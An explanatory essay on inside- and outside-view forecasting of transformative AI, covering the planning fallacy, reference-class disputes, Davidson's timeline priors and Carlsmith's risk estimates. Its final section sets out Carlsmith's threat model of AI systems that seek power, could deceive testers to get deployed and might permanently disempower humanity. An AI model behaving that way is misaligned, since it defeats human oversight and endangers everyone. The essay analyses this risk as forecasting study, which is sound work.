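# The Outside View and the Inside View in Forecasting Transformative AI, and How to Read Shifts in Expert Opinion

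## What the outside view and the inside view are

The outside view and the inside view are two ways of making a forecast. A forecaster who takes the outside view finds out how often an outcome occurred in similar past cases and expects the present case to follow that record, while one who takes the inside view reasons from the details and causes of the present case. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew the distinction in the 1970s, while studying why people misjudge how long their projects will take. People who forecast transformative AI (AI whose effects on the world are at least as large as those of the industrial revolution) now use it too. They have many arguments about how such AI might arrive but no record of earlier arrivals, so their forecasts depend heavily on which method they trust.

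The standard illustration comes from a team Kahneman belonged to in 1976, which was writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israeli schools. After about a year of good progress, he asked each member to write down privately how many months remained until a complete draft could go to the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's expert in curriculum development to recall other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch, and to say how long they had needed from the same stage. The expert replied that about 40% had given up and that, as far as he could recall, the rest had all taken seven to ten years. He rated the current team slightly below average. The team set the forecast aside, carried on, and finished about eight years later. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo published the story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*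 (1993), and *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* (2007) reprints the passage.

The teams that the expert recalled are a reference class, a set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to the present one to supply a frequency. The 40% is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome within a reference class. The outside view of the project is therefore "a 40% chance of failure, otherwise seven to ten years", and the inside view is "about two years". Kahneman later explained in *Beware the 'inside view'* how the team had reached the shorter figure. Its members extrapolated from the number of chapters they had planned and the time the first two had taken. But the first chapters were easier than the rest, and nobody had planned for the divorces, illnesses and quarrels with bureaucracies that followed.

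The expert, Seymour Fox, had written down much the same number as everyone else. He knew how the other teams had fared, but he had not connected that knowledge with his own forecast until Kahneman asked. The story is weak evidence for the method because it covers only one project, and the reference class consists of cases that one man could remember on the spot. Kahneman himself calls the outside view's accuracy in this case a fluke. He makes a more modest argument for the method, that a forecaster can use a well-chosen reference class to estimate roughly where the answer lies and to spot an inside view that is far from it.

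### Why plans run late, and how far the evidence reaches

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, called this kind of error the "planning fallacy" and offered an explanation. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. Each disruption is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. If there are ten independent hazards, each with a 10% chance of occurring, the chance that none occurs is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A planner who considers the hazards one at a time can dismiss each as unlikely and so underestimate the chance of delay. The outside view avoids this problem because it uses completion times from past projects, which already include the effects of whatever went wrong.

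Kahneman and Tversky proposed that forecasters keep the inside view's intuitive estimate as a starting point, then move it toward the class average, moving it further the less predictable the outcome is. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books sell 4,000 on average, and the editor's guesses correlate with actual sales at 0.6. The corrected forecast keeps 0.6 of the gap between the two figures, which gives 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

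Controlled evidence on planning came later. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students in the last term of an honours thesis when they would hand it in. Their best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but the 33 who finished before the researchers stopped keeping records took an average of 55.5. When the students assumed that everything would go as badly as it possibly could, their forecasts averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half met their own worst-case date. Yet their best guesses correlated with the outcomes at 0.77, so students who expected to take longer tended to do so, even though their inside views underestimated the time overall.

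Another experiment in the same paper tested a remedy. The researchers gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks, and the computer recorded when each student finished. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group also recalled this, then worked out the date they would finish if they behaved as usual, and described a plausible series of events leading to that date.

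| Before forecasting, students | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error, in days | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| received no prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29.3% |
| recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38.1% |
| recalled them and linked them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60.0% |

Memory alone had no effect. Linking it to the present task removed the optimism, but the average error stayed the same size, because some students now erred late by enough to balance those who still erred early. Forecasts can be unbiased as a set without being accurate, a distinction that popular accounts of this research tend to omit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, advises in *Planning Fallacy* (2007) that people ask an experienced outsider how long similar projects took and accept the answer as true. But when Buehler and colleagues had other students predict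 when the unprompted group would finish, these observers were no more accurate than the students themselves. They guessed 8.5 days on average, which was 1.7 days too pessimistic, while the students had been 1.3 days too optimistic.

A strict outside view would have done badly in that experiment. The students reported that they usually finished such work 1.3 days before the deadline, which implies about 5.7 days for the one-week deadline and 12.7 for the two-week deadline. They actually took 4.3 and 9.1 days on average. In another study, a forecast based on habit would have been exactly right. LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* reports, from later work by the same researchers, that Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which they said was their usual margin. Buehler and colleagues did not know why their own students had finished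 earlier than usual. Perhaps a short tutorial done for course credit resembled the students' earlier assignments less than one essay resembles another.

These results are weak evidence about forecasts made decades ahead. The students were predicting their own work over days or weeks, and they had many close precedents. An AI company announcing when its next system will be ready is in a somewhat similar position, so the planning fallacy gives some reason to expect it to be late. Someone watching the field from outside is closer to the observers, who erred in the opposite direction. Neither comparison helps much in predicting how large the effects of AI will be once it arrives, because that is not a question about finishing a task.

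Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1977 that long-term forecasting always lacks directly relevant data on past outcomes, because the distribution that matters lies in the future. They gave the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of a cure for leukemia as examples of nearly unique problems. They thought an expert had only the details of the case to go on for such questions, and they expected the expert to be overconfident as a result. In the studies they cited, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained some unknown quantity, but the true value typically fell outside the range more than a quarter of the time. Weather forecasters avoided this overconfidence, probably because they see the same patterns repeatedly and learn the next day whether they were right. Nobody who forecasts transformative AI gets that kind of practice. The economist Robin Hanson nevertheless holds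 that futurists should look for a class of similar cases, and Yudkowsky replies that for unprecedented events the choice of class determines the answer.

### How the terms widened

Yudkowsky's objection depends on a strict definition of "outside view". In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a 2005 mailing-list post, he reserved the term for cases where a forecaster can look up what happened the last dozen times someone tried nearly the same thing. Picking analogies to suit a thesis did not qualify. The 2013 forum post *Model Combination and Adjustment* used a looser definition, which requires only the assumption that something will behave roughly like other similar phenomena. In conversation, people came to use the term much more broadly still.

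Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, catalogued the result in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). From memory of what he put at hundreds of conversations, he listed the things he had heard people describe as the outside view:

- reference-class forecasting, the original meaning;
- trend extrapolation, such as dating AGI by extending the growth of world output (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work);
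- averaging several methods, with weights chosen by intuition;
- correcting for a suspected bias, for example by pushing one's timelines (forecasts of when a given level of AI capability will arrive) later because one's friends are all enthusiasts;
- deference to the many, where deference means adopting an estimate because of who holds it: a survey of experts, a market, conventional wisdom;
- distrust of the strange, the feeling that a claim sounds too much like science fiction to be true;
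- priors, including those that come from raw intuition;
- the timelines model of the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

His list for "inside view" is just as mixed. It includes detailed causal models, any model at all, deference to a few trusted people, expertise in the subject, intuitions from imagining a scenario in detail, and trend extrapolation with an argument for that particular trend. Cotra's model is on this list as well.

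Kokotajlo said that each of these methods has its place, but he objected to giving them all the same label. Reference-class forecasting has a record of success, and a person who says "on the outside view this seems unlikely" gains credibility from that record even if the remark rests only on distrust of the strange. His rough impression was that only a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He also rejected a method he had once used, which was to combine some outside views and some inside views using intuitive weights. He thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments did not support it. He therefore proposed that people drop both terms for good and name the method they are using, such as "I am extrapolating a trend" or "I am deferring to the markets".

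Some readers thought Kokotajlo's proposed taboo went too far. One reviewer objected that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", yet nobody proposes to retire those words. The reviewer saw tabooing a word as a temporary exercise to remind speakers why they wanted the concept, after which they could use the word again, and would have been satisfied with asking people what they meant. Kokotajlo called that version sensible but stood by his own. He said his view depended on how the taboo works out in practice, and he suggested polling the community.

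Another commenter defended the wide sense. Forecasters using the methods on the first list look for patterns and treat them as evidence, while those using the second look at mechanisms and make specific claims about what causes what. This difference seems real and useful, because a pattern can stop holding when conditions change, while an account of a mechanism can leave out a part. But it fits the lists imperfectly. Deferring to a trusted few involves no mechanism, and deferring to the many involves a pattern only if someone has checked how often the many were right. The commenter also didn't claim that pattern-based reasoning inherits any scientific backing, which was the confusion that had originally worried Kokotajlo. The strict sense of "outside view" guards against that confusion better, since a forecaster who uses it has to give a reference class and a count.

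### Probability, odds and Bayes' rule

A base rate is where a forecast can start, and forecasters then need a way to move it as news comes in. Bayes' rule supplies one, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 40% is odds of 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

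where the prior odds are those before the evidence and the posterior odds those after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, with P(E | H) standing for the probability of E if H is true, the same rule reads

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The base rate puts the odds that the curriculum team gives up at 2 to 3, a probability of 40%. Now suppose, as an invented example, that the Ministry loses interest, and that this happens to 60% of the teams that eventually give up and 20% of those that finish. The likelihood ratio is 60/20 = 3, so the new odds are 6 to 3 and the probability of giving up rises to 67%. Counting teams gives the same answer. Of 100 teams, 40 give up, and the Ministry loses interest in 24 of them; 60 finish, and it loses interest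 in 12 of them. So of the 36 teams in which the Ministry loses interest, 24 give up.

How much evidence should change a forecast depends on its likelihood ratio, not on how vivid it is. News that every team receives, whatever its outcome, has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's forecast. Two people can accept the same argument and agree on its strength, yet remain far apart because they started with different probabilities. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 raises a probability of 1 in 1,000 to only about 9%, but raises a probability of 1 in 10 to about 92%.

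A base rate and a prior are different, although people often use the words interchangeably. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that base-rate data are facts about how similar cases turned out, whereas a prior is whatever a person believed before the latest evidence came in. A prior may be pure intuition. A person may also learn the base rate last, as the members of Kahneman's team did when they heard it only after writing down their own estimates.

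### Superforecasters and domain experts

Much of the evidence on AI forecasts compares superforecasters with domain experts. Superforecasters have earned the title through high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, usually on questions that resolve within a year or so. Domain experts are recognized for their knowledge of the subject and may have no forecasting record. Superforecasters correspond loosely to the outside view, and domain experts to the inside view. The blog Conversable Economist describes reference-class forecasting as one of the techniques that superior forecasters use, but a superforecaster can also reason from causes, and a domain expert is often the only person who knows the base rate. In Kahneman's story, the outside view came from Fox, the domain expert.

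Both groups now give probabilities for AGI and for existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Many of those forecasts extend decades further into the future than the forecasts that earned superforecasters their title.

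## Choosing a reference class and calculating a base rate

A forecaster who wants a base rate for advanced AI first needs an event and a date that others can check. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) asked whether AGI would exist by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. AI transforming the economy is a different event, and forecasting it may require different past cases.

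The forecaster next lists several candidate classes before looking up any frequencies, because someone who already knows the frequencies can pick the class that gives the answer they want. Counting then requires a rule for what belongs in each class and a source that records failures as well as successes. Davidson listed 11 great technological achievements, which took a median of 75 years, but he drew them from fields of research that had succeeded. He tried to correct for that bias in his more cautious estimate. Finally, the forecaster compares the base rates. If they roughly agree, the choice of class matters little. For AI they differ widely, partly because the classes apply to different questions.

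### Four candidates for AI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) put AI in the class of general-purpose technologies, alongside electricity and the internet. As Prospect magazine describes the argument, these "normal" technologies are important enough that people think of the world as before and after them. This view contrasts with treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

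This class is mainly useful for estimating how quickly the effects of AI will unfold. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan argues that developers must turn a new method into a product, early users must adopt it, and people and organisations must then adapt, with a speed limit at every stage. He compares this process to the electrification of factories. A forecaster who accepts the comparison expects the effects of AI to unfold over decades and does not shorten that estimate much when a new model scores well on a test, because the test does not show whether products built on the model are useful.

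The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual effects don't put AI in the same reference class as earlier technologies, since a different sort of technology may also have gradual effects at first. It concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong if the question is whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It focuses instead on whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, and says that it might. Another critic, in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, reads Narayanan as expecting a gradual path over the next few decades to AGI, or something very like it, that could substitute for people in much of what they do. If so, the critic argues, "normal" is the wrong word.

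Much of this dispute is about what event is being forecast, rather than which reference class to use. The record of earlier technologies is good evidence of how fast firms and governments adopt a tool that people must learn to use. It is weaker evidence about a system that could do some of the learning and reorganising itself, and the history of electricity cannot settle whether AI will be such a system. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) offer another classification in *AI as Social Technology*. They complain that writers on AGI treat it less as a technology than as a philosopher's stone that will dissolve human institutions.

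Using past predictions of catastrophe or salvation as the reference class gives a much lower base rate. The LessWrong contributor taw put belief in the Singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, reports taw's claim that such beliefs have come true 0% of the time. Even if that count is right, it doesn't show that the next such belief has no chance, just as seeing the sun rise three times out of three doesn't justify certainty about the fourth morning. A record of failures is also weak evidence about human extinction in particular, because nobody would be left to record a success.

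Warnings about AI have a short and mixed record. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many people expected AI to be manipulating elections by now, and that this has not happened. They add that most observers were surprised by the popularity of AI companions and by the delusions that flattering chatbots seem to encourage in some users. Counting failed warnings therefore measures how well people predict harms, but leaves out the harms that nobody predicted.

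The arrival of a more capable species is the most alarming class and has the fewest usable cases. Other human species and many large animals disappeared after modern humans spread, while rats and wheat did very well. The less capable side did not design the newcomer in any of these cases. The comparison also holds only if AI behaves as an independent rival. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that it will, so a forecaster has to settle the main disagreement before using the class. Even a set of agreed cases can support opposite forecasts. In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2010 post, Hanson called earlier examples of contact the obvious class for predicting contact with aliens. Yudkowsky replied that one could equally read those contacts as a trend toward peace as technology advanced, and so predict extremely peaceful aliens.

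Hanson's own reference class for AI is jumps in the rate of growth. According to figures Yudkowsky quotes, animal brains appeared around 550 million BC and doubled in size every 34 million years. Human hunters appeared in 2 million BC and doubled in number every 230,000 years, while farmers appeared in 4700 BC and doubled every 860 years. The industrial economy began around 1730 and doubled every 58 years at first, but now doubles about every 15. Hanson extrapolated from these jumps to a next growth mode in which the economy would double every one to two weeks.

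That forecast rests on only three transitions, and the base rate they imply depends on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of the economy. The shifts to farming and to industry both fall within the last 6,700 years or so, which gives a rate of about 0.3% per decade. But the three earlier modes each lasted between 7 and 16 doublings, and the industrial economy has already doubled between 5 and 20 times, so by that measure another jump could come at any time. The size of the jump is also uncertain. Growth sped up roughly 150-fold, 270-fold and 60-fold at the three transitions, if industry is measured by its present rate. Dividing the current doubling time of 15 years by those numbers gives a new doubling time between three weeks and three months, so Hanson's shorter figure must come from a different way of fitting the data. The three transitions also provide no basis for identifying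 AI as the cause of the next jump.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky exchange

Yudkowsky's strict definition of the outside view came out of a debate with Hanson in October 2005. He wanted data that were close to independent and identically distributed, meaning repeated draws from one unchanging source, such as rolls of a single die. He thought no past situation resembled the arrival of AI as closely as one roll resembles another, and concluded that nobody could predict when AI would arrive.

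Hanson answered that claims of uniqueness form their own reference class. People have often predicted events they described as unprecedented. One could collect these predictions and find out what fraction came true, and after how long. That would give a useful estimate of the chance of the next such event, even for someone who knew nothing else about it. A statistical model could then account for other features of the predictions.

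Yudkowsky considered the class Hanson proposed biased, since Hanson had a fair idea of what he would find when he suggested it. He asked why Hanson had not chosen predictions about technology instead, or predictions by people whose names end in N. There was also no existing list of cases, so someone would have to choose them, and a person who expects novel predictions to fail will tend to remember the ones that did. The curriculum teams in Kahneman's story, by contrast, were an obvious class. Yudkowsky declined to say what makes a class obvious because he expected people to interpret any criteria in their own favour.

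Hanson replied to Yudkowsky the same day, quoting Kahneman and Lovallo's warning that people treat important decisions as unique even when useful statistics are available. He wrote that even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement because the inside view is so often bad. He compared this with the success of simple linear models, which often beat the intuition of people who think they know better.

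That comparison is weaker than it looks, because researchers had to check many answers to establish that simple models succeed, and nobody can yet do that for forecasts of AGI. But Yudkowsky's standard would rule out a base rate for almost anything new, and Hanson's proposal was at least research that somebody could carry out. Sixteen years later, Davidson still listed a similar count as future work. He suggested collecting technologies that people had predicted between about 1850 and 1920, and that had seemed wildly ambitious at the time, and calculating what percentage had arrived.

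In 2010 Yudkowsky named the problem "reference class tennis", in which each side answers one class with another. He showed how easily he could do this himself by grouping self-improving AI with the divide between non-life and life and the divide between evolution and human design, then concluding that anyone who expects things to carry on roughly as before will look absurdly cautious. Whatever happens, someone can say afterwards that the class that fit was the right one. They can compare AI to the origin of life if it transforms the world from a single place within a short time, to the invention of agriculture if growth speeds up across the whole economy, or to the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel if nothing happens.

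Yudkowsky's test for a reference class was that the new case should differ from the old ones no more than they differ from one another. For example, a student who finished the last three assignments a day or two before the deadline will probably do the same with the next. Brains, farms and factories are not similar enough to form such a class. For AI, Yudkowsky preferred to reason from causes and accept vague, qualitative predictions, such as that some AI will eventually improve itself very rapidly.

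Yudkowsky also objected to using the outside view to end an argument. Hanson had advised readers to expect "excuses" for why the next jump in growth would be an exception, and had suggested that people favour inside views because they can show off their knowledge that way. Yudkowsky argued that experiments on homework and Christmas shopping cannot show that a forecaster should stop gathering arguments about AI. Hanson protested in the comments that he had spent a great deal of time on those arguments and had never tried to close the discussion. He described the two views as ends of a continuum, with people using surface features whose value is widely known at the outer end, and more internal concepts and longer chains of inference at the inner end. He wanted Yudkowsky to look at how well others had fared with concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky wanted to list the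 events themselves without such labels.

Yudkowsky's exercise of removing the label from a reference class exposes weaknesses in both his class and Hanson's. Without its label, Hanson's class shows that brains, hunters, farmers and factories each grew faster than what came before them, which implies little about software. Yudkowsky's class contains two events, which he chose because they were enormous. His criticism of the method is still better than his substitute for it, because a vague causal prediction gives no probability to check, and a forecaster planning for the next decade needs one.

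### The reference class problem

Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the reference class problem. A 60-year-old who smokes and runs marathons belongs to the classes of 60-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners, each with its own death rate. Combining the features gives a closer match but leaves fewer people to count, and the only perfect match is the person in question. The philosopher Alan Hájek, who reviewed Davidson's report, has argued that a version of the problem arises even if probability is not defined as a frequency, because other accounts of probability must also say which facts a probability depends on. He therefore takes the probability of one thing given another as the basic notion. For a forecaster, this means a base rate is incomplete without the class it came from.

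In a 2023 interview quoted by Conversable Economist, Kahneman considered how to predict the success of a film whose director has made several others. The reference class could be that director's films or films of the same genre, and he saw no single right answer. He recommended using more than one class, advice he attributed to Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford specialist in planning large projects. If the statistics roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they differ, the forecaster needs to think further. Agreement is less reassuring when the classes share most of their cases, or when the same people left the failures out of all of them.

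### Davidson's calculation

Most of the classes above yield a comparison or a pace, while Davidson's method yields a probability. He begins with a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of N days. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and treated all values of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability of another sunrise is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

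Applied to AI, the rule treats each year of research as a trial that might have produced AGI. Researchers usually date the field from a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed trials. The rule then gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson rejects this result because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. The rule is also sensitive to trivial choices such as the length of a trial. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of AGI in the first ten years becomes 99%.

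His solution is to replace Laplace's 50% with a lower starting value, f, the probability that the first trial succeeds. He still imagines one success before the research begins, but places it among 1/f imaginary trials instead of two. After n real failures there is one success in 1/f + n trials, so the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (1/f + n)

Write A for 1/f + n. The next trial fails with probability (A − 1)/A. If it does, A rises by one, and the trial after that fails with probability A/(A + 1). The chance that m trials in a row all fail is

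(A − 1)/A × A/(A + 1) × … × (A + m − 2)/(A + m − 1) = (A − 1)/(A + m − 1)

because each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

The years 1957 to 2026 count as 70 failed trials, assuming that no system meets Davidson's definition before the end of 2026. For the ten years from 2027 to 2036, a starting value of 1/300 gives a probability of 10/(300 + 70 + 9) = 10/379, or 2.6%. A starting value of 1/1000 gives 0.9%, and 1/50 gives 7.8%.

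Davidson uses reference classes to estimate f. If a fraction q of similar projects succeed within k years, the formula rearranges to 1/f = 1 + k(1 − q)/q. In an example with invented numbers, he supposes that researchers solve 25% of hard problems in computer science within 20 years. That gives 1/f = 1 + 20 × 3 = 61, so f is 1/61. The table shows the values of f he took from four real classes and what each implies for the next ten years.

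| Reference class | Davidson's value for f | Chance of AGI in 2027–2036 | How informative he finds the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible but ambitious technologies that a serious research field sets out to build | at least 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | at least 0.3%; 2.6%; 7.8% | most |
| High-impact technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or on a stricter reading 1/300 | below 5.6%, or 2.6% | weakly |
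| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 4.8% | somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 4.0% | least |

The technologies under development in 2020 are a check on the method. Researchers in several fields were pursuing something transformative, and if each field were given a high f, the formula would predict more revolutions per decade than anyone has seen. The limit of 1/130 rests on only two past transformations. The data are best for the mathematical conjectures, because someone had already measured how long such problems stay open, but proving a theorem is probably the least like building AGI. Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for f, with 1/300 as his central value.

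The argument over reference classes has therefore become an argument over f, which largely determines the result. Seventy years of failure matter much less than people tend to suppose, since they reduce the chance of success in the next year only from 1/300 to 1/370, or from 1/1000 to 1/1070. Someone who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 at well under 1% can't justify that by the long wait alone. They must also believe that, before any research began, AGI was likely to take many centuries.

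The failures do count as evidence against optimistic starting values. Suppose someone in 1956 had given equal weight to starting values of 1/100 and 1/1000. The chance of no AGI by 2020, 64 years later, is 61% under the higher value and 94% under the lower, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 in favor of the lower. The weights on the higher and lower values therefore move from 50:50 to 39:61.

### What counts as a trial

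Calendar years are a crude unit because 1957, when only a handful of people worked on AI, counts as much as 2026. This matters more if the count starts earlier. One could start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have tried to automate their work since the first societies. With f at 1/300, Davidson's forecast for 2036, made from the end of 2020, would then fall from 4.2% to 0.22%. But an ancient year contained far less technical progress than a modern one. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period before 1956 counted as 139 to 220 trials, and the forecast rose back to about 3%.

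For the period since 1956, he also tried measuring research effort, counting each 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI as a trial. He used percentages because returns diminish and nobody knows even roughly how much work AGI requires. He then set the chance per trial so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, would produce the same forecasts as the calendar method. AI grew faster than that. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers had risen by about 11% a year over two decades, which he took as a rough guide to growth in the number of researchers.

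At 11% growth, each calendar year contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 70 years to 2026 therefore count as about 174 typical years of failure, and the next ten years count as about 25. With f at 1/300, the formula gives 25/(300 + 174 + 24), or 5.0%, nearly double the 2.6% from calendar years. Faster growth increases both past failures and future chances, but the failures are added to a fixed 300, so the denominator grows by less than a third while the numerator grows to 2.5 times its size. The forecast rises proportionally less when f is higher. At 1/50, it goes from 7.8% to about 10%.

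The estimate rises further when a trial is defined as a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. As of the end of 2020, Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% with trials based on calendar years, 8% with research effort and 15% with computing power. The last figure depends on a forecast of spending. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, the largest system he considered in 2020, had cost about $4.6 million to train. On one set of central assumptions, he got 7% if the largest training run of 2036 cost $100 million and 13% if it cost $100 billion.

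Davidson reached 15% by also giving half the weight to a count that begins only when training runs reach a rough estimate of the computation a human brain performs in two weeks. Starting so late discards nearly all the past failures. It also introduces a claim about what drives progress, which brings the method closer to the computing-trend models that many inside views rely on. Davidson acknowledged that this part of his report departed from its spirit. His overall estimate, which combined all three kinds of trial and allowed a 10% initial probability that AGI is impossible, was about 8% by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

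Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a visual guide to the report, describes the model as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, meaning attempts that each succeed with the same probability. A commenter on the guide called the approach useless, objecting that AGI research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability.

Davidson can answer part of the commenter's objection. He chooses f by asking how likely success is over several decades, so dividing a year into months increases the number of trials but lowers the chance per trial, and the forecast doesn't change. He also built models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave AGI a much lower chance in the early years, but after about 50 years they agreed with the simple model to within a factor of two, provided he held the chance of success within a century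 fixed and assumed nothing about how many steps remained. Neither point addresses the commenter's deeper worry that f is a guess presented as a measurement. Davidson more or less accepts this, and says that different people using his framework would get different results.

### Progress that the calculation ignores

Davidson asks the reader to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956. Each year this person learns how many researchers and how much computing power the field used, and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing else about what AI systems can do. Each year without AGI therefore counts as a failed trial, and it lowers the forecast by the same small amount whether or not machines learned to translate languages that year.

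In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI. For readers who felt they could rule out AGI in the next few years, he suggested counting the years to 2025 as failures in advance, which reduced his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. Those years have now passed without a system that meets his definition, so his model now gives the lower figure without that assumption. The model doesn't account for what AI systems learned to do in the meantime. If they moved closer to AGI over those five years, that progress was evidence for a higher probability, but the estimate still fell.

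No one knows how accurate such forecasts are, either. Davidson wanted to apply the method to the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter most in the twentieth century, and to check whether events it gave a 10% probability happened about 10% of the time, but he left that test for later. He also described cases where a forecaster should set the method aside. The number of transistors on a chip grew at a fairly steady rate for decades, so extending the trend to the target made more sense. Once Apple has announced the release date of the next iPhone, a forecaster can use that date instead of a base rate.

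## Building a detailed argument and combining it with a base rate

Davidson's calculation doesn't depend on what AI systems have learned to do. To use evidence about the systems themselves, a forecaster needs an argument. A common method is to break the outcome into steps, assign each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) used this method to estimate the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Like Davidson, he was writing for Open Philanthropy.

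### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans in pursuit of objectives and carry them out. And they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people. He calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Power helps with almost any objective, so an APS system with a faulty objective would have a reason to acquire power and to stop people from taking it back. Six premises lead from there to catastrophe by 2070, and Carlsmith gave each a probability:

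1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total (65%).
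5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity (40%).
6. That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true. Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

or about 5%, a figure that Carlsmith had raised to more than 10% by May 2022.

A critic might build on his own reasons for doubting each premise. Developers may need planning systems less than he expects, because collections of specialised tools could do the same work. Tests should expose many faulty systems before anyone deploys them, since a system could hide a fault only if it aimed to be deployed and could deceive its testers. Smaller accidents should give some warning before a trillion-dollar one. Against these doubts, he expects some developers to be much less careful than others and to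 put pressure on the rest. He compares $1 trillion in damage to about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is very far from a complete loss of human control.

The result is sensitive to the two premises he rated at 40%. A reader who doubles both, to 80%, gets 21%, and a reader who halves both gets 1.3%. Their results differ by a factor of 16, even though they accept the same structure and agree on four of the six numbers. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

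He also had two doubts about the argument as a whole. First, it describes a very specific way for things to go, and he suspects that such visions of the future are usually wrong. Second, the people he discusses the subject with most are, like him, heavily selected for being worried about it. He calls these "outside view" doubts and says he tried to allow for them, hazily, in his probabilities. They are outside views only in the loose sense, since he had no list of earlier visions or count of how many came true.

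### How superforecasters rated the premises

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters to review the report and rate its premises. They first worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and could revise their forecasts one last time in May 2023. Carlsmith published the final medians in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), and the table shows them beside his original figures. The "so far" columns give the probability that a premise and all those before it are true.

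| Premise | Carlsmith | So far | Superforecasters | So far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe ones much harder to build | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. More than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Humanity permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
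| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

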